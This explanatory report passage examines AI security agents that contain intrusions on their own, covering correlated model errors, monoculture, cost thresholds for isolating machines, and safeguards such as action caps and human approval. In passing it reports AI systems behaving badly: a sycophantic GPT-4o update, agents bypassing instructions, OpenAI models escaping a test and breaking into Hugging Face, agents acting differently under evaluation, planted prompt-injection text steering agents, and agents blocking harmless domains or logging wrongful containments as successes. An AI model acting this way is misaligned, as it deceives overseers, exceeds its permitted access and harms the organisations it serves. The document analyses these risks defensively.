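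One advantage of a shared failure is that a single diagnosis serves everyone. CrowdStrike found the faulty file within 78 minutes and could tell all its customers how to remove it. Ten thousand unrelated mistakes by agents would each need a separate investigation.

### What agents in different organisations share

A security vendor will often use one underlying model for an agent it sells to thousands of companies. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) warns that agents with similar models and overlapping training data may settle on similar strategies even if the firms using them don't cooperate. For example, any customer of an agent built on GPT-5.2 could lose access to harmless billing or staff domains like those the model blocked in the OpenSec tests.

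Customers also share the vendor's instructions to the model. On 16 April 2026 Anthropic added a line to the instructions for Claude Code, its programming agent, to make the agent less wordy. The line made the agent's code worse, and the company removed it four days later. According to InfoQ (2026), weeks of internal testing had shown no problem, and only broader tests revealed a 3 per cent drop in quality. An instruction to be brief could also lead a security agent to skip a check for every customer who received the new instructions.

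An update to the model can have the same effect. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the model began to flatter users and encourage impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company began to withdraw the update three days later. A security agent with that tendency might agree too easily with an alert or an anxious administrator.

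Agents may also read the same threat feed, a list of addresses and files that a supplier considers malicious. If somebody entered "/" in such a list, as happened at Google in 2009, agents that trusted the feed could all start blocking legitimate websites.

A misleading public event can cause the same error in agents from different suppliers. Agents from a dozen vendors could have received Defender's false alert about the DigiCert certificates within hours of each other, and any that accepted it, as the Microsoft assistant did, could have isolated healthy machines. Staged rollout limits the harm from new instructions or a new model, but it can't hold back an alert that another company's product sends to everyone.

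Attackers could also cause a shared error deliberately. Planted text influenced some of the agents' actions in the OpenSec tests, and text that fools one copy of an agent will probably fool others. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which considers how insurers could cover AI agents, mentions planted instructions that spread from agent to agent. It distinguishes three risks: dependence on a few model providers, losses with a common trigger, and harm that arises when agents interact. In the third case, one company's agent might block a supplier, and the supplier's agent might mistake the failed connections for an attack and shut down its order system.

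Such events can be rare and still matter. If one shared event every 1,000 days misleads a tenth of the agents, the correlation in the example is about 0.01, even though nine out of ten mistakes are purely local. Very different patterns can also produce that correlation with the same average of ten failures a day:

| Shared event | Organisations it disables | Failures on other days |
|---|---|---|
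| One day in 11 | 110 | None |
| One day in 1,000 | 1,000 | About 9 |
| One day in 100,000 | 10,000 | About 10 |

An insurer or regulator who knew only p and ρ could not tell which of these to prepare for.

### The argument over software monoculture

Security specialists have debated a similar problem since 2003, when Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues warned in *CyberInsecurity* that most of the world's computers ran Windows and therefore had the same flaws. A worm such as Slammer could spread from one to the next using the same attack. They argued that a spare computer protects its owner against a random fault but not against a flaw that both machines have. They recommended using more than one kind of system, as farmers grow more than one crop.

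The trade group that published their report had opposed Microsoft's dominance during the US antitrust case, but the reasoning applies whichever company is dominant. The argument was mainly about attacks, and the CrowdStrike crash showed that a shared fault can cause an outage without an attacker. After the crash, the digital rights group EFF (2024) revived the argument and noted that three companies controlled half the market for endpoint security.

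One objection to diversity is that it is expensive. In the published exchange *Monoculture* (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003), Dave Aucsmith observed that an airline standardises its fleet to make it cheaper to buy, operate and maintain, rather than buying many types of aircraft to guard against a design defect grounding one of them.

Bruce Schneier, who had helped write the 2003 report, later criticised its reasoning himself. Schneier (2010), in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, accepts that monoculture is dangerous but argues that:

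- Computers with the same software still differ in their settings, networks and other defences. The Storm worm reached at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims.
- One system that experts have secured is safer than two that less expert staff look after.
- Two systems are little better than one, since the diversity that protects crops comes from hundreds of varieties.

Local differences are the best support for the claim that agents err independently. An agent in a hospital and a copy of it in a bank read different logs about different people, so the same weakness will usually cause errors on different days.

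*Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008) reports that a 2007 workshop for the US Air Force found a trade-off in having experts set up every computer identically. This prevents the mistakes that local administrators would make, but any flaw in the software then affects every machine. The same trade-off applies to agents. If each company writes its own rules for its agent, some will forget to bar it from isolating the sign-in server. A vendor's well-tested default rules would prevent that, so they would lower the error rate p but raise the correlation ρ.

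Suppose default rules cut p from 0.002 to 0.0005 but raise ρ from 0 to 0.01. The 10,000 agents then cause an average of five outages a day instead of 20. But with 100 repairs a day, the total time victims wait for repair rises by about a quarter, because more outages happen at once. The default rules would probably still be the better choice, since each outage does harm even when there is no wait for repair.

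After the CrowdStrike crash, the Foundation for American Innovation cited the workshop's findings to argue that a concentrated market can be secure if vendors add automated diversity, which means randomly varying details such as where a program keeps its data in memory so that one attack doesn't work everywhere. But according to the workshop report, this turns some break-ins into crashes. A crash is better than a break-in for someone protecting secrets, but the technique does little to prevent outages.

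The market may also produce too little diversity. Freedom to Tinker's *Monoculture* (2004), a blog post, notes that everyone who adopts a popular product raises the risk for its other users and has no reason to consider that added risk. A company will sensibly pick the most accurate agent it can afford, and it gains almost nothing by choosing a different one to shorten other companies' wait for repairs after an outage.

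### How often different models make the same mistake

Using different models reduces shared errors only if the models fail on different things. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this with multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. In one set of results from 71 models, pairs that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. In another set from 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

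Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that the mistakes of models from different developers become more similar as the models improve. Buyers who choose strong models may therefore get similar errors whichever company they buy from.

Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers, each of which used a randomly chosen model to pick the best quarter of applicants for interview. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3 per cent if each employer had chosen independently at random. The comparison exaggerates the role of error, because some applicants were weaker and good judges would also have agreed to reject them.

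Several studies from 2026 measured the extent to which models err on the same questions, which is closer to ρ in the formula. They include *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (forecasting), *Hidden Clones* (models that interpret images), and *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (rough numerical estimates). Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models which of two answers was better in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*.

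| Study | Models compared | Correlation of errors |
|---|---|---|
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini | 0.77 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error* | Different small models | 0.59 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 |
| *Hidden Clones* | Image models from different families | 0.53 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Leading models paired with small open-weight ones | 0.07 |

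According to the forecasting study, human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. Replacing analysts with agents whose errors correlate more strongly could make organisations' mistakes more alike, even if the mistakes became rarer.

All these studies gave the models the same questions, but agents in different companies rarely investigate the same incident. *Shared Item-Level Error* found that one model's errors on repeated attempts at the same question correlated at 0.91. These errors were almost unrelated after accounting for the average error on each question. If security agents behave similarly, they will tend to make similar errors on an alert they all receive and independent errors on local alerts.

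Agents' errors can be correlated overall even when few of their decisions concern shared alerts. If errors correlate at 0.6 on shared alerts and not at all on others, and agents are equally error-prone on both kinds, the overall correlation reaches 0.01 when one decision in 60 concerns a shared alert.

No one appears to have measured the relevant correlation, which is between wrongful containments by different agents. Barnes gave every model the same simulated incidents but doesn't report whether they made mistakes on the same ones. All the models acted too readily, which raises p for each of them but doesn't necessarily raise ρ.

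Correlations between pairs can also understate how often all systems fail at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2 per cent, about two and a half times what the pairwise correlations predicted. This is the result we would expect if a few problems defeat every model, though 17 is a small number and a faulty answer key would also make every model look wrong.

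### What diversity buys and what it costs

Suppose the 10,000 organisations split evenly between two agents, and each agent's errors affect all its users but are unrelated to the other agent's errors. The largest likely failure then affects 5,000 organisations instead of 10,000, but such failures happen twice as often. The average wait for repair falls from 50 days to 25. With ten agents whose errors are unrelated, the wait would be five days, but there may not be ten strong models that meet this condition.

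A company can also use diversity internally by letting its agent act only if a second model agrees. Hossain and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of what this achieves. In their test the three leading models were right about 92 per cent of the time and the small open-weight ones about 66 per cent:

| Second model | Both wrong | First right, second disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Another leading model, if errors were independent | 0.6% | 7% |
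| Another leading model, with the measured correlation | 4.8% | 3% |
| A small open-weight model | 3.6% | 30% |

On its own, the first model is wrong 8 per cent of the time. Checking its decisions with a second leading model removes less than half of those errors, but would remove more than nine-tenths if the two models' errors were independent. The small model catches slightly more errors because it makes different mistakes, but it would also delay correct decisions in nearly a third of all cases. During an attack, those delays could be worse than the errors.

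Shared errors also weaken majority votes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of questions, but a vote among them scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent. When models were wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time.

Checking against other evidence would be more independent than asking another model. For example, the published list of fingerprints exposed Defender's mistake about the DigiCert certificates. Two models that read only Defender's alert could easily have agreed that the certificates were malicious.

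### Small errors that nobody adds up

Ten outages a day, each at a different organisation, affect 10,000 organisations in 1,000 days, as many as one outage that hits them all at once. The large outage leads to an inquiry, as the CrowdStrike crash did, but after a small one a technician reconnects the server and the company may never tell anyone.

An agent could therefore get much worse without its users noticing. Suppose a change to the vendor's instructions raises p from 0.001 to 0.003. Each company now has an outage about once a year instead of once every three years, and would need many years of records to be sure of the change. Across all 10,000 companies, outages rise from 10 a day to 30, which would be obvious on the first day to anyone with the complete count.

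Even a vendor with plenty of feedback can be slow to recognise such a change. Anthropic began looking into complaints about Claude Code in early March 2026, but at first it struggled to tell them from normal variation in user feedback, and its own tests didn't initially reproduce the problem. Three separate changes had affected different groups of users at different times, so together they looked like a vague, inconsistent decline. Anthropic fixed the last of them on 20 April. A company whose security agent makes one serious mistake a year has far less to report than programmers who may use a coding tool all day.

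Some mistakes are never counted. If an agent isolates a healthy server, it may log the action as a successful containment, and it also writes the report that staff read afterwards. Staff may believe the report and rebuild the server, as some organisations did after Defender's false alert.

A vendor could look for sudden rises in the number of the agent's actions that customers soon reverse. The measure would be rough, because staff also reconnect machines after cleaning up real infections. It would also miss any mistake that the customer accepted as correct.

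## How much authority the cases support giving AI agents

A company that gives an AI agent authority to respond to attacks accepts some mistaken containments in order to stop intruders sooner. Whether this is worthwhile depends mainly on how fast intruders move and what the agent can cut off.

### How fast intruders move

CrowdStrike (2026) reports that breakout time, the time between an intruder's first access and their move to a second system, averaged 29 minutes among criminal groups in 2025. The fastest took 27 seconds. CrowdStrike describes the average as 65 per cent faster than in 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year. SecurityBrief US's *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (2026) reports that in one intrusion, attackers began copying data out within four minutes of getting in.

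A person can approve a containment within 29 minutes if someone is on duty and reads the alert promptly. At night, if no analyst starts until eight, the intruder may have hours before anyone responds.

The 22-second hand-off between criminal groups that Kutscher reports is less alarming than it sounds. The first group now often installs the second group's malware during the original break-in, so the measured time ends when that malware arrives, which may be well before anyone uses it. Help Net Security reports that hand-offs appeared in only 9 per cent of Mandiant's investigations in 2025, up from 4 per cent in 2022.

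The median time intruders spent inside a network before discovery rose from 11 days to 14, which Mandiant attributes largely to espionage and North Korean IT worker schemes. A ten-minute wait for approval makes almost no difference against a spy who has been in the network for two weeks. Speed matters most against criminals who spread quickly, such as ransomware groups.

### Attacks that automatic containment stopped

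Microsoft Defender's attack disruption feature connects related alerts and can contain a device or an account without human approval. In Microsoft's account of an attack on QNET, a direct-selling company, a user opened a malicious file, which used a legitimate Windows program to fetch more malware. Two detections fired in the same second. Defender took 102 seconds to connect them and choose a response, and it had cut the computer off from the network within 128 seconds of the first alert.

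The 128 seconds don't include the time before the alert. According to Microsoft's timeline, the file was opened between 08:30 and 09:22, although another part of the same account gives the time as about 09:23. If the earlier range is right, the malware may have had up to 53 minutes before Defender detected it, and faster containment would not have shortened that delay.

Other cases suggest that a single action can protect many machines. By Microsoft's account, Defender saved a medical research lab from a large attack in August 2023 by containing one compromised user account. The first signs of the attack appeared at about 4 a.m. on a Friday. Cyber Security News reports that in an early 2024 attack on a multinational with about 2,100 user devices, Defender responded within two minutes of detection and prevented the encryption of more than 2,000 of them.

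Microsoft measured these results itself and chose which cases to publish. Nobody can know how far each attack would have gone if a person had responded ten minutes later. In one published case, attackers had copied the credentials for an entire company network before automatic containment cancelled an administrator's sessions, which was too late to prevent a full compromise.

The cases are also weak evidence about the AI agents now on sale. Microsoft describes attack disruption as a set of purpose-built models and detectors, whereas an agent built on a language model reads logs and chooses among many actions. The cases show that fast containment can work when a specialised detector is right, but they don't show how often an agent would be right.

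### What the outages count against it

Containment can do more harm than the attack it is meant to stop, as Google's suspension of Railway may have done. Barnes writes that security teams teach junior analysts to fear a wrong containment more than a missed one, because isolating the wrong server stops the business.

An attacker can also cause the outage on purpose. *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026), a paper from the security training organisation SANS Institute, describes attackers who create convincing signs of an intrusion so that automatic defences disable the company's own access. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) reports a SANS warning that, in certain conditions, attackers could use Defender's new isolation feature to disable all user accounts. More accurate detection might not help, because there really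 is an attacker in the network, and the harm comes from a response the attacker can predict.

However, most of the largest outages, including CrowdStrike's and Cloudflare's, were not caused by a machine's judgement about an attack. They support limiting an agent's privileges and releasing its updates slowly, but give little reason to doubt its diagnoses.

### When acting is worth the cost

A simple rule shows how much the choice depends on the machine. Let C be the cost of the containment, A the loss it averts and p the probability that the alert is true. Isolating a company's own machine costs C whether the alert is true or false, because the machine is offline either way. Doing nothing costs an average of p × A. The agent should therefore act if:

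p > C ÷ A

If isolating a laptop costs $500 in lost work and averts a $50,000 loss when the alert is true, isolation is worthwhile when the alert has more than a 1 per cent chance of being true. Isolating a domain controller, a server that checks sign-ins for a Windows network, might cost $400,000 because hundreds of people can't work, and avert a $2 million loss. The threshold is then 20 per cent.

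That rule compares acting with doing nothing. If a person can decide within minutes, the agent gains less by acting alone, and the rule for suspending cloud accounts applies instead. With D as the extra damage an intruder does while the agent waits, and a person who always decides correctly, acting at once is better only if:

p > C ÷ (C + D)

| | Laptop | Domain controller |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of isolating it (C) | $500 | $400,000 |
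| Loss averted if the alert is true (A) | $50,000 | $2 million |
| Threshold if nobody is available | 1% | 20% |
| Extra damage while waiting for a person (D) | $5,000 | $200,000 |
| Threshold if a person is available | 9% | 67% |

These figures are invented, but the gap between the two machines would remain even if the figures changed a lot. A smaller action can lower the threshold as much as better detection can. If blocking one compromised account from the domain controller cost $20,000 and prevented half the loss, the threshold for acting would be 2 per cent.

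With a 1 per cent threshold, the agent could isolate 99 healthy laptops for every infected one and still break even on paper, but employees would soon demand that somebody switch it off. Microsoft says it maintains 99 per cent precision for device isolation, a far stricter standard. Under the rule, a laptop with an even chance of infection would be well worth isolating, since a $500 isolation would avert an average loss of $25,000. Microsoft may accept some missed attacks because customers who lose trust in the feature will turn it off. Liability also matters, since a vendor that pays nothing for wrong containments has less reason to avoid them.

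### When the agent's confidence is wrong

The rule requires a probability, and an agent's stated confidence may be a poor substitute. In a well-calibrated system, about 60 per cent of the alerts rated at 60 per cent turn out to be true. Suppose only 15 per cent of an agent's alerts rated at 60 per cent are true. Isolating the laptop still saves an average of $7,000, but isolating the domain controller loses an average of $100,000, even though the agent's figure made it look like a clear gain.

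If the agent states 60 per cent confidence, isolating the laptop is a mistake only if that figure is more than sixty times too high, whereas isolating the domain controller is a mistake if it is more than three times too high.

The OpenSec tests suggest that errors of this size are realistic. Several models had a precision of roughly 69 per cent, but every test incident included a real attack. If only one incident in ten were real, and an agent made as many wrong containments per harmless incident as per real one, its precision would fall to about 18 per cent. That is easily enough to justify containing a laptop but slightly too low for a domain controller, even when nobody is available to ask.

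Errors shared between machines or companies are worse because they can increase both an agent's confidence and the damage. When Defender's faulty detection labelled DigiCert's certificates a Trojan, an agent that counted each affected computer as separate evidence would have grown more confident with every false alert. Microsoft calls the two detections at QNET independent, but both came from Defender and may have relied on the same sensor data, so one fault could have made both wrong.

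The cost rises when many victims need help at once. Suppose the domain controller's $400,000 represents eight hours offline at $50,000 an hour. If other companies' agents have made the same mistake and repair takes 13 hours longer, C becomes $1.05 million and the threshold rises from 20 to about 53 per cent. An agent can't tell when it acts whether this will happen, so any limit has to come from outside the agent.

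### Safeguards that carry over to agents

A company could give an AI agent a list of systems and accounts it must never touch. McAfee planned a list of protected system files after the 2010 outage, and Cloudflare blocked staff from disabling products in its internal accounts after the 2025 storage outage. An agent's list could name the domain controllers, the backup system and the emergency administrator accounts. Microsoft lets customers exclude user accounts and other assets from automatic responses, but advises against it because it weakens protection. An attacker who reaches an excluded machine faces no automatic response, though a company can reduce that risk by having the agent call a person at once when it sees trouble there.

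The list has to be built into the software that carries out the agent's actions, because the agent may ignore a list that exists only in its instructions. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns that agents may bypass such instructions to reach a goal. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a test of hacking ability escaped their test environment through an unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026). OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for that test, so normal use should be safer.

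A cap on actions per hour limits the damage an agent can do by mistake. After its February 2026 outage, Cloudflare planned a breaker that stops changes when they happen too fast. Suppose a false alert reaches 1,000 laptops and each isolated laptop costs the company $500. If the agent can isolate only five an hour, the company loses $2,500 in the first hour instead of $500,000. But a real worm could reach hundreds of machines in that hour, so the agent should alert a person when it reaches the cap. The vendor also needs a cap across all its customers, because an error that takes down five machines at each of 10,000 companies causes 50,000 outages without any one company seeing an alarming number.

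**Actions that expire.** Microsoft's device isolation ends automatically after a set time, and staff can end it sooner. If isolating the domain controller lasted one hour instead of eight, C would fall to $50,000 and the threshold to 2.5 per cent, provided that someone checked the machine within the hour. Otherwise, the intruder would get the connection back. The limit has to give someone time to check, which may take several hours at 4 a.m. Expiry also works only if ending the action ends its effects. Google reopened Railway's account within minutes, but the outage lasted about eight hours.

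Staff should be able to repair a security tool's mistakes without relying on that tool. A computer that Defender has isolated can still exchange data with Defender, so staff can release it remotely, which McAfee's customers could not do when their PCs lost networking. But this fails if Defender itself breaks, as it did for some users in August 2026. An agent that can disable accounts could also lock out the people who would reverse its mistakes. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026) advises organisations to test how their defence would continue if the AI tools failed or gave unreliable output. At least one administrator login should work without the agent or the sign-in service it can cut off, and staff should practise using it.

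A vendor can give a new model to some customers first and keep the old one ready, as CrowdStrike now does with detection rules. It has to wait much longer before releasing a model to everyone, though. A crash shows up within minutes, but reliably detecting a rise in wrong containments from 1 to 2 per cent of decisions takes about 2,300 checked decisions with each version. A company whose agent makes five decisions a day would need more than a year. A vendor whose first customers' agents make 500 a day in total would need about five days, if customers reported which decisions were wrong.

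### Safeguards that carry over badly

Test sets of known-good files work because a legitimate copy of svchost.exe is identical on every computer running the same version of Windows. But an agent judges situations, which differ between companies, so the Australian Signals Directorate tells organisations to test AI tools in their own environment, with noisy and incomplete data. A company could replay its own past incidents, including false alarms, to see what the agent would have done. This test is useful, but the agencies behind the joint guidance warn that agents may behave differently during evaluations, so a good score is weaker evidence than a clean scan of known-good files.

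Reproducing a fault is also harder with an agent, since it may act differently on the same alert. Investigators therefore depend on logs of what the agent read and did, which can be very long and repetitive, according to the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners. The agencies advise running agents without write access to the logs. Even with perfect logs, one successful rerun doesn't prove that a fix works.

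Alert-only trials, in which a tool reports what it would have done without acting, work well for an intrusion prevention system that makes a thousand mistakes a day, but they are likely to miss rare mistakes. If an agent would wrongly isolate a domain controller once every two years, a 30-day trial has about a 96 per cent chance of not showing the mistake. The trial is still worth running for laptops, where the agent makes decisions often. For the domain controller, staged attacks and staged false alarms would be more informative, though staff can only stage situations they think of.

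### What vendors, agencies and sceptics recommend

Microsoft wants customers to leave automatic containment on and recommends full automation. It notes that attack disruption also runs without approval on the "semi" setting. This could surprise an administrator who chose that setting to keep people involved. Customers can exclude a group of devices entirely, but Microsoft advises doing so only for a few. Microsoft, which sells the product, argues that security teams can undo every automatic action.

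Microsoft's design is more cautious than its advice. Device isolation currently applies only to workstations, which is close to the laptop case. For more important machines, Microsoft offers containment that depends on the device's role, according to Petri's *Microsoft Defender XDR Boosts Security with New AI Attack Disruption Capabilities*.

Government agencies are warier. In the joint guidance that CISA (2026) announced on 1 May, six agencies say organisations should use AI agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. They also say people should approve high-impact actions in advance, and the system's designers or operators should decide which actions those are. Under the C ÷ A rule, this means a person should estimate C for each kind of machine before an incident, because an agent that sets its own cost estimates can justify any action.

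The agencies also suggest having several agents approve moderate-risk actions, and adding a person when the stakes are high. Approval by several agents is weak protection if they share a model or make similar mistakes, as leading models often do.

The Australian Signals Directorate's separate advice on cyber defence allows more automatic response. It accepts autonomous actions that are "narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible", which would cover isolating a laptop for a few hours. In its July statement after the Hugging Face break-in, the Directorate called agents a potential "force multiplier" for defenders, but asked organisations to widen agents' autonomy only as evidence about them improves. None of this advice gives a number for how sure an agent should be before acting.

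Sceptical practitioners object to unlimited authority more than to automation itself. Enriquez asks for safeguards that depend on an account's privileges, so that software treats an administrator's account differently from an intern's. This follows from the attack he describes, which does the most damage when the defence disables powerful accounts.

### Whether human approval works any better

People made or approved the harmful change in several of the outages. A reviewed firewall rule took down Cloudflare in 2019, an employee switched off Cloudflare's file storage in February 2025, and somebody typed the "/" that made Google warn users against almost every website in 2009. If people make these mistakes too, a company might conclude that asking for their approval first only adds delay.

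Cloudflare's December 2025 outage is the strongest case for this view. Cloudflare said the testing tool that staff switched off "had no effect on customer traffic". A second person reading the same description would probably have agreed.

Human approval has worked better when the approver had information from outside the tool. The forum user correctly overruled Defender's alert with a single check, comparing the certificate's fingerprint with DigiCert's list. An approver who sees only the agent's summary is much more like Cloudflare's second reader. Repeated approval requests also wear people down, and the Australian Signals Directorate lists oversight fatigue among the risks.

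The earlier calculation assumed a perfect reviewer. If the reviewer approves every real alert but catches only a share q of the false ones, waiting for approval is worthwhile if:

q > (p × D) ÷ ((1 − p) × C)

For the domain controller, this gives:

| Probability that the alert is true | Share of false alarms the reviewer must catch |
|---|---|
| 30% | 21% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 75% |
| 80% | No reviewer is good enough |

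A tired reviewer who approves nearly everything makes matters worse at most levels of confidence. For the laptop, asking even the most careful reviewer is pointless once the probability passes 9 per cent. Sending people only the rare, high-stakes decisions gives them time to check each one properly.

Taken literally, the table would let an agent isolate a domain controller by itself at 80 per cent. The trouble is that such alerts are too rare for anyone to confirm that the agent's 80 per cent means 80 per cent. The cases therefore support different authority for different actions:

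| Action | Harm if it is wrong | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate a laptop or cancel one employee's sign-ins | One person loses a few hours' work | Act alone, within an hourly cap |
| Isolate an ordinary server or block an outside domain | A team or a service stops | Ask first, and act briefly if nobody answers within minutes |
| Isolate a domain controller or disable administrators' accounts | The whole company may stop, including the people who could reverse it | Ask a person |
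| Delete data or rebuild a machine | Recovery depends on a good backup | Ask a person, even during an attack |

The third row is riskier at 4 a.m., when an intruder may reach the domain controller before anyone wakes up. A company could let the agent block a single account there in the meantime, or pay someone to be on call. In the example, an on-call analyst who answers within minutes cuts the cost of waiting from $2 million to $200,000.
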